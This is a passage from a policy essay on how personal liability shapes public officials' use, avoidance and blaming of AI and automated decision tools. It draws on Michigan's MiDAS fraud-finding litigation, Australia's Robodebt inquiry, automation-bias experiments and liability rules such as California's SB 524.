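An agency can also protect itself by giving up a task. In 2003, Greyson Yoe, an eight-year-old boy, suffered a fatal electric shock while waiting for a bumper car ride at a county fair in Ohio. Two inspectors from the state's Department of Agriculture had passed the ride as safe the day before, and later admitted that they had ticked off key electrical items without checking them.

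The department and its employees faced civil and criminal action. Instead of training its inspectors better, the department appears to have chosen to stop protecting the public from this kind of electrical hazard. If it no longer promised to check the wiring, nobody could accuse its inspectors of checking it badly. Saving money may also have made the choice more attractive, because the department had a tight budget.

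An agency that uses AI could make a similar choice. Suppose a family sues because a caseworker ignored a high risk score and a child was badly hurt. The agency could respond by training caseworkers to investigate high scores, or it could stop producing scores. Without scores, future plaintiffs couldn't use them as evidence, but caseworkers would also lose the warnings. The caseworker might have been willing to keep using the tool but would have no say in the decision.

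Ohio has since become generally immune from damages over how it performs public duties, including inspections, as the court explained in *Abdou v. Dept. of Agriculture*. That gives the state less reason to stop inspecting, but also less reason to inspect carefully. After a ride broke apart at the 2017 Ohio State Fair and killed 18-year-old Tyler Jarrell, the legislature also added inspection standards and set qualifications for inspectors, according to OSU Farm Office. Detailed rules like these make it harder for an agency to protect itself by doing less.

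### Why Italian public employees do not use AI

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Italy's public administration department (Dipartimento della Funzione Pubblica) surveyed public employees on generative AI. It received 8,114 responses and published the results in *Ascoltare per innovare*. Respondents chose to take part and were not a representative sample. About 40% said they used AI in their daily work.

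Those who did not use it gave mostly practical reasons:

| Reason for not using generative AI | Share of non-users |
|---|---|
| They do not know how to use it | 35.9% |
| Their organisation has not authorised it | 33.5% |
| They do not need it for their work | 31.1% |
| They have no time to learn | 14.1% |

No more than 14% said they distrusted the tools. The published results did not include legal liability among the reasons, so the survey cannot show how many employees worried about it. Some of those who said they didn't need AI might have been reluctant to admit fear.

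Among senior managers who did not use AI, 43.8% said they did not know how, and 24.6% said they had no time to learn. Both figures are higher than for non-users as a whole. Senior managers have the most reason to fear liability for what they sign, because they approve large decisions, but training would probably help these non-users more than a change in liability rules.

The lack of authorisation is harder to interpret, because an agency's leaders might not have approved AI for several reasons: they feared blame for a mistake, wanted to protect personal data, or had not yet bought a tool. In the survey, 41.3% of people in central government said their organisation did not use generative AI, compared with 14.1% in universities. The Court of Auditors can hold both groups to account, so liability to the state cannot easily explain the whole gap, although central government may handle more sensitive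 cases.

The survey also shows how easily AI use can go unrecorded by an agency. Nearly four in five employees who used AI relied mainly on tools their employer did not provide, with 66.2% mostly using free online versions and 12.9% paying for their own subscription. They were not necessarily hiding this use. Only 11.1% of all respondents said their organisation had guidelines on using AI, so many may have had no instructions about what to disclose.

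When asked about the main risks of AI in government, about half of respondents chose the security of data or information. No more than a third chose another option, correctly assigning responsibility when something goes wrong, and even they might have been thinking of the agency's or the software company's responsibility rather than their own.

Most of the responses probably came while the liability shield was still in force. The department could repeat the survey now that officials are again liable for gross negligence. But a fall in AI use would not prove that liability caused it, because agencies are also buying new tools and training their staff.

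More direct evidence, such as Yu and colleagues' interviews and the clinician's comment quoted earlier, is much thinner. It shows that liability gives some people a motive to avoid AI, but not how many act on it. Neither the Italian survey nor this evidence isolates the effect of personal liability on whether officials use AI. If only some officials gained legal protection, a study could isolate that effect by comparing how often protected and unprotected officials logged in to the same tool before and after the change.

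### When avoiding AI is good judgment

Some tools should not be used. An Australian official who refused to calculate a welfare debt by the Robodebt method would have been right, whether out of concern for the recipient or fear of legal action. A fall in AI use after a lawsuit therefore does not by itself show that liability has made officials too cautious.

Suppose that, after a lawsuit, a police department's detectives run 200 face recognition searches a year instead of 400. If the 200 dropped searches used blurred images, for which the top match is correct only 5% of the time, the detectives lose 10 correct leads and avoid 190 wrong ones. If the dropped searches used clear images, for which the top match is correct 60% of the time, they lose 120 correct leads and avoid 80 wrong ones. Searches fall by half in both cases, but dropping the clear images is much more likely to harm the public.

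Frakes and Gruber addressed a similar problem by examining patient outcomes. Doctors who faced no lawsuits provided less care, but their patients did not do measurably worse, which suggests that some of the extra care other doctors provided was wasteful. A researcher studying avoidance could likewise test whether decisions got worse when officials stopped using a tool. The agency could run the tool in the background on cases officials had decided without it, then compare its outputs with what later turned out to be true.

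The researcher could also look at which cases officials keep away from the tool. Good judgment should lead them to avoid it where it is often wrong, and fear to avoid it where a mistake would attract attention. These cases can overlap. For example, a face match from a blurred image is more likely to be wrong and to end in a lawsuit, so a detective who refuses to run the search might be careful, afraid or both.

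## Shifting blame to the system, the vendor or a colleague

An official who has to use an AI tool may still hope to blame someone else when it goes wrong. For example, if the benefit manager who stopped a disabled man's payments had to explain the decision to a newspaper, the manager could blame the director who approved the software, the company that built it or the clerk who never passed on the man's letter. The director could reply that the company had promised accurate results, and the company that it had built what the agency ordered.

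Any of these explanations might be true. An official who truthfully reports that someone else made the decision is not shifting blame, but outsiders have trouble telling a true excuse from a false one. In a large computer project, almost everybody involved has an excuse that is at least partly true.

Some officials may follow an AI system's advice so that they have an excuse if the decision turns out to be wrong. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) notes that people may follow a computer's advice to minimise their own responsibility.

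### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall on whoever handled the case last. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, compares such people to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver. They have little control over an automated system but absorb the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. The pilots reacted wrongly, but automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

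If an agency sends one caseworker 120 fraud flags a day, the caseworker has less than four minutes for each in a seven-and-a-half-hour working day. A caseworker who also can't see why the software flagged a claim will sign off on the flag with hardly any checking. When an innocent person complains, the agency can truthfully say that a trained employee reviewed the case.

Personal liability can make this worse, because someone suing for damages has to name a defendant, and the caseworker's name is on the form. But the official who makes the final decision sometimes does have real control over it. The detective in the phone shop case, for example, had reasons to doubt the match and time to check it. How much blame someone deserves depends on what they could have found out and changed.

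### How Michigan automated its fraud findings

Michigan had a well-documented dispute over who was responsible for a government computer system. In 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). Around the same time, the state's auditor found that the agency might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments. The agency hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which began handling claims in October 2013.

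MiDAS used fixed decision rules, not machine learning. It compared what claimants had reported with records from employers and other agencies and flagged any discrepancy. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, which the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) reproduces. The questions were whether the claimant had intentionally given false information and why they had believed they were entitled to benefits. One of the possible answers was "I needed the money". MiDAS automatically made a finding of fraud if the claimant gave certain answers or didn't reply within ten days. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the benefits.

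Many of the discrepancies did not exist. In a later appeal, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (published on FindLaw), a dissenting judge gave the example of a woman who collects benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS would spread her earnings over the 13 weeks of the quarter and show her earning $100 a week in January, so her truthful report that she earned nothing that month would look false.

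The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a state review of 22,427 of them found that 93% were wrong. That rate applies only to the fraud findings, not to all the claims MiDAS handled. The agency later reviewed more cases, including some that staff had worked on. The table shows the results reported in SBAM's *UIA to Refund $20.8M After Nearly 70% Fraud Cases Overturned*.

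| How the agency reached the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| Both groups | 62,784 | 70% |

Investigators seem to have prevented some errors, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of cases. But more than two in five of the findings they worked on were wrong. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency Making Progress in Reviewing Insurance Fraud Determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in an interim count of these cases to wage averaging. Blaming only the investigators who started from an averaged wage would put them in a moral crumple zone, because they could work carefully and still reach the wrong answer.

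### Managers who blamed the software

For most of the automatic findings, there was no caseworker to blame. Patti Jo Cahoo said she learned of the finding against her only in December 2015, when the agency rejected her new claim for benefits. She was later evicted because she could not pay her rent. In 2017 she and several others filed a federal lawsuit against three contractors and nineteen agency staff members.

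Six managers asked the courts to dismiss the case on grounds of qualified immunity. They argued that MiDAS, not the managers, had made the false findings, and that no earlier case required officials to stop using a computer system because of reports that it performed badly.

In January 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, rejected both arguments. "MiDAS did not create itself," the judges wrote. The managers had put it into operation and overseen it, and the complaint alleged that they enforced its findings knowing that most were false. The court said it was already clear that the state must give people notice and a chance to be heard before taking their property. If victims also needed an earlier case with nearly identical facts, it reasoned, officials could escape liability by adopting new technology.

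The court clearly rejected blaming the machine, but it had to assume that the complaint was true. It also dismissed two other constitutional claims and warned the plaintiffs that they would need evidence for the remaining one.

By 2021 the parties had gathered that evidence. The table, based on *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), shows how some of the defendants explained their roles and how the trial judge ruled.

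| Defendant | Explanation | Ruling in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharon Moffett-Massey, agency director from April 2014 | She was unaware of serious problems, and staff had no reason to think automatic findings were illegal | Claim continued |
| Stephen Geskey, head of policy | He had advised against the automated fraud rules, but nobody acted on his advice | Claim continued |
| Shemin Blundell, head of restitution and collections | Her work had nothing to do with these fraud findings | Claim dismissed |
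| Doris Mitchell, head of the bankruptcy unit | Her staff only prepared files for the state's lawyers | Claim dismissed |
| Debra Singleton, head of overpayment collection | Her unit only collected money, and she could not stop it | Claim dismissed |
| CSG, which managed the project | The agency made the final decisions | Claim continued |
| FAST, which built the software | It followed the agency's instructions in good faith | Claim continued |

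Geskey's case shows that having objected may do little to settle who was responsible. He testified that he had repeatedly recommended changes to the fraud rules, but it was unclear whether he made the recommendations to Moffett-Massey, her predecessor or both. After federal officials criticised the automatic findings, he drafted the agency's reply defending their legality, and Moffett-Massey signed it. Her name was also on the fraud questionnaires as the person who authorised them, although much of MiDAS was in place before she became director.

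The three dismissed managers had not approved the unlawful policies or knowingly gone along with their development. Singleton said she did not know about the 93% error rate, and Mitchell did not know of any problems with the automatic findings. Judging people by their own conduct and knowledge is fair to each of them, but it gives managers a reason not to ask how often the software is wrong. Those who ask might later have to explain why they did nothing about the answer, so not asking is safer, at least under this part of the law.

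An agency can also divide the work so that hardly anyone is liable. In Michigan, one team wrote the forms and others collected the money, so the collectors could truthfully say that they had never decided who owed it.

### Contractors who blamed the agency

CSG had advised the agency and helped prepare its request for bids, which required software that could "automatically adjudicate all issue types without staff intervention". The agency followed CSG's recommendation to average a claimant's earnings when the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible figures, but ignored CSG's advice to make the questionnaire clearer.

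CSG argued that its advice had not caused the harm because the agency was free to reject it. The judge did not accept that this ended the case. He relied on *Warner v. Orange County Department of Probation*, in which a New York probation department had recommended that a man attend Alcoholics Anonymous, a programme with religious content. A judge made the final decision, but the appeals court held the department responsible because judges could be expected to adopt such recommendations without investigating them.

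The same reasoning could apply to a vendor whose AI only gives advice. The vendor can argue that officials were free to override the AI. But if the vendor knew they almost never did, a harmful decision was a foreseeable result of bad advice. Evidence of defensive deference would then strengthen the case against the vendor, because it would make the official's decision easier to predict.

FAST had a better argument, since it seemed to have little control over the agency's policies. The judge still left causation to a jury, because FAST had built the system, agreed to prepare templates for its letters and promised that it would comply with the law. He rejected FAST's defence that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. That defence covers a company that relied on the law as it stood, but Michigan law already required the agency to appoint representatives to examine claims.

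Private companies in FAST's position cannot claim qualified immunity. A court could therefore hold a contractor liable for a system even if the officials who ordered it were immune. This did not mean that CSG or FAST had to pay, and the claims against both were still pending in June 2023.

### Why the last two managers won

In 2023 the Sixth Circuit granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey. The court stood by its 2019 decision, but the trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone MiDAS had affected, and only four people's claims against the two managers remained. The evidence showed that none of the four had lost benefits they were receiving at the time. The agency had instead tried to recover old payments, and it took their money or refused them new benefits months or years after the fraud findings.

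Before then, it had sent each of them notices explaining how to appeal. The majority found no earlier case that made these notices and appeals clearly inadequate. It did not decide whether the notices and appeals were unconstitutional, so officials elsewhere learned little about what they must do.

The plaintiffs warned that officials could now use new technology to avoid liability. The majority replied that it would have reached the same result if employees had done all the work. It agreed that it made no sense to let a computer program decide whether someone had intended to deceive the agency. But each manager was liable only for their own conduct, not for every defect in MiDAS merely because they were in charge. The trial judge had linked them only to the questionnaires and notices.

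The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide. In her view, the harm occurred when the agency issued the fraud findings, so later appeals could not cure it. She also thought a jury could find that the two managers had knowingly broken the law, and wrote that they appeared "to argue their incompetence as an excuse".

Given the two rulings, officials can't expect a court to accept blaming the software as a defense, but they may still win if the plaintiff can't connect them personally to the part of the software that caused the harm. That connection is easier to show for a detective who signed a warrant application than for a director who approved dozens of forms.

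Arkansas officials had less success claiming immunity in a dispute over home care. In 2016 the state replaced nurses' judgment with an algorithm to set how many hours of help disabled people received, and many lost hours. In *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022), the Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, let recipients pursue a due process claim against state human services officials. People who depend on home care feel a cut immediately, unlike the four remaining Michigan plaintiffs, whose benefits had already ended. In both states, the main legal question was how officials had treated people before taking something away, not whether the algorithm was accurate.

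### Making the state answer instead

Other Michigan claimants sued the agency itself. Grant Bauserman had collected benefits for about six months when the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He appealed on time, but the agency still took his tax refund. It later admitted he had done nothing wrong and returned the money.

Bauserman sued under the Michigan Constitution, not Section 1983. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven judges held in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people can seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, unless the constitution assigns enforcement to another branch of government or another adequate remedy exists. They also held that the state, unlike a city sued under Section 1983, is responsible for what its agents do even when they were not following official policy.

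Two of the three dissenting judges thought that only the legislature should create such a right to damages. The third would have applied an older test, under which Bauserman could not seek damages. The majority's rule helps someone harmed by an automated system, who no longer has to work out which of nineteen employees designed the questionnaire or prove that one of them violated a clearly established right.

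Three months after the ruling, the state agreed to pay $20 million. The settlement covered about 3,000 people, according to Carr, although MiDAS had wrongly accused around 40,000. The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) notes that a 2019 ruling in the case had reduced the number who qualified. Under that ruling, a claim was timely only if the person brought it within six months of losing property. Separately, the state had begun refunding $20.8 million in 2017 to people whose fraud findings it had reversed, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

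The settlement money came from the public. MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024) reports that the legislature set it aside in September 2022. Managers, like indemnified police officers, might therefore have little financial reason to be more careful. But they could still suffer in other ways. Moffett-Massey lost her post as head of the agency in January 2017, when the state moved her to "special projects", and then spent six years as a defendant in the federal lawsuit.

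### Naming individuals after Robodebt

Australia also made the government pay, but it investigated individuals much more publicly. Its Robodebt scheme used a crude averaging rule, not AI, and made nearly the same error as MiDAS. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second half. The rule would spread the earnings evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, so the person would appear to have earned A$1,000 in each one, even while out of work. The government would then tell the person to disprove a debt that might not exist.

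Officials could not plausibly say that a complicated machine had misled them. In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers had advised that averaging in this way did not fit the law. The government used it anyway until late 2019.

A royal commission, a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, reported in July 2023. It named ministers and senior officials and described what each did. It found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected the finding. A sealed part of the report recommended that other bodies consider action against certain people.

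The consequences for individuals came slowly:

- **Public-service discipline.** In September 2024 an inquiry found that twelve current and former public servants had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It named two former heads of department, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon. Because they had left the public service, it could not impose penalties on them.
- **Corruption inquiry.** The National Anti-Corruption Commission decided in June 2024 not to investigate six people whom the royal commission had referred to it. After its own watchdog criticised how it had made that decision, an independent reviewer reconsidered it. In February 2025 the commission announced that it would investigate all six.
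- **Compensation.** The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$112 million in compensation, in addition to refunding or cancelling debts. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, after victims used evidence from the royal commission to reopen their claim.

The government paid the compensation, while the named officials faced damage to their reputations and careers. An inquiry of this kind can assign responsibility to several people, and can criticise someone who ignored a warning even if no victim could sue that person. But an official might expect such an inquiry only after an enormous scandal, and the years between the decision and the finding weaken its deterrent effect. Officials who have retired by then have even less to fear from discipline.

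Robodebt also shows why legal warnings matter for blame. A caseworker who followed the averaging rule in good faith might never have seen the lawyers' advice. A senior official who had seen it and let the scheme continue had the power to act on it. Blaming the caseworker would clearly have made them a moral crumple zone.

### Suing the designer when the judge is immune

In the Michigan case, people could sue some of those who had run the system. But someone harmed by a judge's bail decision cannot sue the judge, so the designer of the risk tool may look like the only available defendant. In 2017 a New Jersey court used the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor scoring tool described earlier, when it released a man before trial. Soon afterward he shot and killed Christian Rodgers. Rodgers's mother, June, sued the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which had developed the tool.

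In *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation*, she argued that the assessment was a defective product. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, upheld the dismissal of that claim in 2020 (*Rodgers v. Christie*). It held that the assessment was not a product under the state's product liability law, because the foundation did not distribute it commercially and because it offered information and guidance rather than a physical thing.

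The decision means that a bereaved family may recover nothing from either the judge or the foundation, because the judge has absolute immunity and the foundation did not sell a product. The judge can say that the score supported release, and the foundation can say that the judge ordered it.

The result might be different for a company that sells software to police departments, because the sale is commercial, or under the European Union's revised product liability rules. But a plaintiff would still have to prove that the tool was defective, and a terrible crime by someone scored as low risk doesn't prove that, because some people in a group correctly rated as low risk will still commit such crimes. If a tool predicts that 2% of people with a certain score will be arrested for violence, 20 such arrests among 1,000 released defendants with that score match its prediction.

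The designer also has less control over a bail decision than FAST and CSG may have had over fraud findings in Michigan, because a judge could reject the assessment, while MiDAS issued the findings itself. Letting victims sue every designer of an advisory tool could lead designers to protect themselves by making their tools recommend detention more often, since a wrongly jailed defendant would have trouble proving that the tool had made a mistake.

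### Whether people accept the excuse

An official may care more about whether the public accepts an excuse than about who a court would hold legally responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which a total of 1,153 participants judged an AI system, its developers and its users after the AI had made a harmful decision. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily.

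The first study tested whether a simple explanation of the AI's decision would change whom participants blamed. In general it did not. But when the explanation showed that the AI had discriminated, for example by race or gender, participants put more blame on the developers and users and no more on the AI.

In the later studies, blame for developers depended mainly on whether the decision seemed fair, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Frontline officials are usually users. If the pattern holds for them, a caseworker can expect more blame for a mistake that leads to a child's death than for one that causes a brief delay, even if the AI's reasoning was equally poor in both cases. Developers would have more reason than caseworkers to worry about a biased system whose individual errors do little harm.

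In Ozer and colleagues' experiment on a judge who released a drunk driver, participants disagreed about whether to blame the AI. Those who thought a machine could deserve blame blamed it about as much as the people involved, while others refused to blame it at all. Neither fairness nor harmfulness made much difference. An official who says that the computer made the mistake may therefore persuade some listeners to blame the computer without improving their opinion of the official.

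Lima and colleagues mention the concern that AI could become a "responsibility shield" by absorbing blame that people deserve. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) supports that concern. In its experiment, people who delegated a task affecting someone else avoided punishment for a bad result more easily if they had delegated it to a machine than to another person.

These experiments differ partly in how much of the decision the human gave away. Someone who delegates a task no longer makes the final choice, while the judge in Ozer's experiment received advice and then decided. People may still blame a judge who makes the final decision. If so, an official who wants to avoid blame would have a reason to prefer full automation to an advisory tool, even though an advisory tool lets the official correct mistakes.

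No experiment described here tested this with real officials, and the results may depend on who offers the excuse. A caseworker whose agency required the software has a better claim to sympathy than the director who bought it. Researchers could test this by describing the same wrongful fraud finding to all participants while varying whether the official blaming the software chose it and whether that official could have overridden it. If participants forgave the director as readily as the caseworker, blaming the software would protect the people with the most control over it.

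## Liability rules that could reduce both overtrust and avoidance

A caseworker who follows a wrong risk score without opening the family's file has been careless, and so has one who rejects a correct score without opening it. A good liability rule would penalise both equally, but would not penalise a caseworker who read the file, considered the score and still made the wrong decision. If one careless caseworker faces a heavier penalty than the other, officials have a reason to follow or reject scores according to which is safer for them. If the careful caseworker could also be penalised, officials have a reason to avoid the tool.

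Rules designed only to stop people from trusting AI too much could miss the more common mistake of rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested how members of the American public and a sample from the US military academy at West Point responded to AI advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

### Answering for the process or the outcome

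*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) distinguishes two ways of holding people to account. Under process accountability, an evaluator judges how someone reached a decision and largely ignores the result; under outcome accountability, the evaluator does the reverse. A detective who checked a face match thoroughly but still arrested the wrong man has little to fear under process accountability and a lot to fear under outcome accountability. A detective who checked nothing but arrested the right man by luck is in the opposite position.

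Negligence law considers both process and outcome, because jurors judge how the official made the decision, but only in cases that ended badly. Suppose a benefit manager accepts 200 fraud flags without opening a file, and ten of the flags are wrong. If two of the ten people wrongly flagged complain, the manager has to explain only those two decisions. A supervisor who picked ten of the 200 files at random would find the same carelessness in all ten.

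*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed experiments on people who expected to justify their judgments to someone else. Accountability reduced some biases, had no effect on others and made some worse. It was most likely to produce careful, self-critical thinking when people learned of it before forming an opinion and did not know what their audience wanted to hear. A detective whose lieutenant is already asking for the warrant does not meet that second condition. Careful thinking was also more likely if the audience was well informed, cared about accuracy and was interested in the process.

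In the experiments that Patil and colleagues describe, process accountability led people to search for more information, estimate probabilities better and waste less on failing projects. One explanation is that outcome accountability raises stress without showing people how to decide well. But outcome accountability did better in one experiment, on tasks that required an overall impression instead of step-by-step analysis. In another, people who had to answer for their accuracy were less likely to use a formula the experimenters had given them. Patil and colleagues see this as a sign of ingenuity, but it would be a problem for an agency whose formula was more accurate than its staff's judgment.

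Higher stakes can also lead people to overtrust AI. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants facing higher stakes took longer to decide and tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong. People who took longer were better at rejecting wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. The experiment varied the stakes, not whether participants had to justify their decisions, but it is a reason to doubt that a larger penalty for errors would by itself improve how people use AI.

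Process accountability has a weakness outside the laboratory. Participants in most of the experiments did not know which procedures their evaluators favoured, so they had to find one they could defend to anybody. Employees usually know what their evaluators favour, and Patil and colleagues warn that they may therefore follow the approved procedure even when it is defective, and use it to excuse a bad result.

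### Whether accountable people check the machine

*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task on a computer. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The researchers told these students that the aid sometimes made mistakes but that the other instruments were always right. On six occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions the aid recommended something the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84 for those without it.

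Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability with a similar flight task in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who were told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors than students who did not have to justify anything. Making students answer for something else, such as their speed, did not have the same benefit. An agency that holds staff accountable mainly for how many cases they close each day may therefore not reduce their automation errors.

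The experiment shows that accountability can reduce overtrust. It does not show that judging the process works better than judging the result, because being accountable for accuracy is closer to being accountable for an outcome. Even so, the experiment is often treated as support for process accountability.

Other studies found mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots of highly automated aircraft they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat search with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors only among students the researchers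 had not made accountable.

Accountability can make people more cooperative with AI. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins (2021) had 40 people work with an AI agent. Those who expected to justify their strategy took more time and shared more resources with the agent.

The closest test to an official's work is *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023), in which 93 people, mostly students, chose five of ten job applicants for each of two posts. A dashboard made to look like an AI recruitment tool rated the applicants. For each post, it overrated two and underrated one, which participants could discover only by opening a more detailed screen. The researchers told one group that AI had produced the ratings, that errors might occur and that they should check. They told another group that European law required its members to verify the ratings, that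 they were responsible for the decision and that they would answer questions about their reasoning.

Participants who were warned about errors checked more than the control group. Records of their clicks and time on each screen show that those who were told about their responsibility did not check more. Yet in a later questionnaire, they agreed more strongly than the others that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.64 in the control group). An official's statement that they checked an AI output may therefore be poor evidence that they did.

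This study was small, so it could have missed a modest effect, and its participants had no job to lose. Still, a plain warning about errors, which costs less than a lawsuit, had a larger effect than a reminder of legal duty.

### Recording reasons for following as well as overriding

Kentucky's judges and Poland's job counsellors had to give a reason only if they overrode a recommendation. Even a little extra work can discourage people from correcting an AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggested labels for data. They were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took more effort.

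Asking officials for a reason whether they follow or override the algorithm's advice removes this difference and also reveals a kind of error that override forms miss. *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, by Busuioc and Alon-Barkat, raises the concern that officials may follow an algorithm selectively, when its advice matches a stereotype they already hold. A caseworker who does this can harm families without filling in an override form, because the caseworker followed the advice.

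Writing a reason for every decision would take a lot of time, and officials would soon start pasting in the same sentence. A faster rule would require officials to record a first view before seeing the AI output, as in the double-reading experiment with radiologists, and to give a reason only if the two differ. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the official and the AI disagree in 100. At five minutes per explanation, this rule would take a little over eight hours instead of 83, plus the time to record the first views.

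The department would have to promise not to penalise an official's first view just because it was wrong. Otherwise officials could protect themselves by recording vague views or guessing what the AI would say. The wording of the request also matters. Patil and colleagues note that changing a word or two can turn a friendly question about someone's reasoning into an accusation.

### Corroboration rules

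Some American states require by law that face recognition matches be corroborated. Washington does not allow agencies to use a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Maryland's 2024 law also requires additional evidence, which police must obtain independently. The independence requirement matters because a line-up built around the software's suspect provides additional evidence that is not independent of the match. Detroit addresses this problem by banning arrests based on such line-ups.

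These rules target detectives who follow the software carelessly. Careful detectives can still use it, and the rules may reduce avoidance, because a detective who knows what counts as enough evidence has less reason to fear running a search. The rules do nothing about detectives who ignore good leads. That may be acceptable in policing, because an arrest takes away someone's liberty, while the police can usually return to a lead later.

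In child protection, ignoring a correct warning can be as serious as acting on a false one. An agency could therefore bar caseworkers from seeking to remove a child because of a risk score alone, and from closing a case with a high score until someone has visited the family. Both rules require evidence beyond the score but leave the caseworker to decide what that evidence shows.

Adding a second person can be a weak safeguard against overtrust. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight-simulation study in which two-person crews were just as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better after the researchers explained the bias and encouraged them to verify the automation's output.

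### California's signature on AI-written police reports

California's SB 524, which took effect in January 2026, covers police reports that officers write using AI. Each police agency must have a policy requiring these reports to include the program's name and a disclosure that AI wrote all or part of the report. The officer must sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct. For as long as the agency keeps the report, it must also keep the first AI draft and a record identifying who used the program and any video or audio the program drew on.

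Officers were already responsible for what they put in their reports, so the signature adds less than it appears to. Participants in the recruitment experiment also said they had done checking that their click records did not show. The stored draft is more useful because it can be compared with the video and the signed report. If the AI wrote that a suspect was holding a knife but the video shows a phone, the signed report will show whether the officer caught the mistake.

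Under the law, a draft also does not count as the officer's own statement. This protects officers who make corrections, because a defence lawyer can't treat a mistake in the draft as an earlier version of the officer's story. An officer who leaves a draft unchanged because the AI got everything right could still look careless, and some officers may change a few words to look diligent.

SB 524 is less effective at reducing avoidance. An officer who writes a report from memory signs no such verification and leaves no draft to compare, even though memory can be wrong too. After the Arizona judge released a suspected drunk driver because of an AI disclosure, some officers may decide that writing reports themselves is safer. Agencies could reduce this difference in scrutiny by checking a random sample of all reports against the video, including those written without AI.

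### Who should pay

If the agency alone pays damages, as American police departments almost always do, those damages give officials no financial reason to follow, override or avoid an AI. Whether officials become more careful then depends on how the agency responds.

Economists disagree about how much liability affects public agencies. In *State Liability*, De Mot and Faure discuss Hans-Bernd Schäfer's objection that governments don't maximise profits and that politicians mainly want to be re-elected. A court may also order a payment years after the responsible politician has left office. De Mot and Faure reply that damages use up money politicians would like to spend on other things. Career officials usually stay longer than politicians, and they want to protect their agency's budget and reputation. De Mot and Faure think voters know too little about accidents to discipline governments enough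 without liability, especially if the victims are poor. But they acknowledge that no empirical evidence settles whether liability makes public authorities take more care.

An agency that responds to liability might train its staff or drop the AI tool. Its incentives are also uneven if victims can sue over a wrongful arrest but not over a crime the police failed to prevent. Making the agency pay shifts this problem from individual officials to the agency without solving it.

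Article 34 of Germany's constitution lets the state recover damages from officials only if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The injured person can collect from the state even if the official could not pay. Officials do not have to reimburse the state for an ordinary mistake, whether they made it by following an AI or by overriding one.

Colorado's 2020 police law requires local employers to indemnify their officers. But if the employer decides that an officer did not act on a good-faith and reasonable belief that the conduct was lawful, the officer owes $25,000 or 5% of the judgment or settlement, whichever is less. If the officer can't pay, the employer covers that share too. The table shows what an officer could owe if a wrongful arrest cost $300,000, the sum Detroit paid Robert Williams.

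| Rule | Reasonable mistake | Careless mistake | Officer knew the evidence was too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency pays everything | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| German recourse | $0 | $0, unless grossly negligent | Up to $300,000 |
| Colorado's capped share | $0 | Up to $15,000 | $15,000 |

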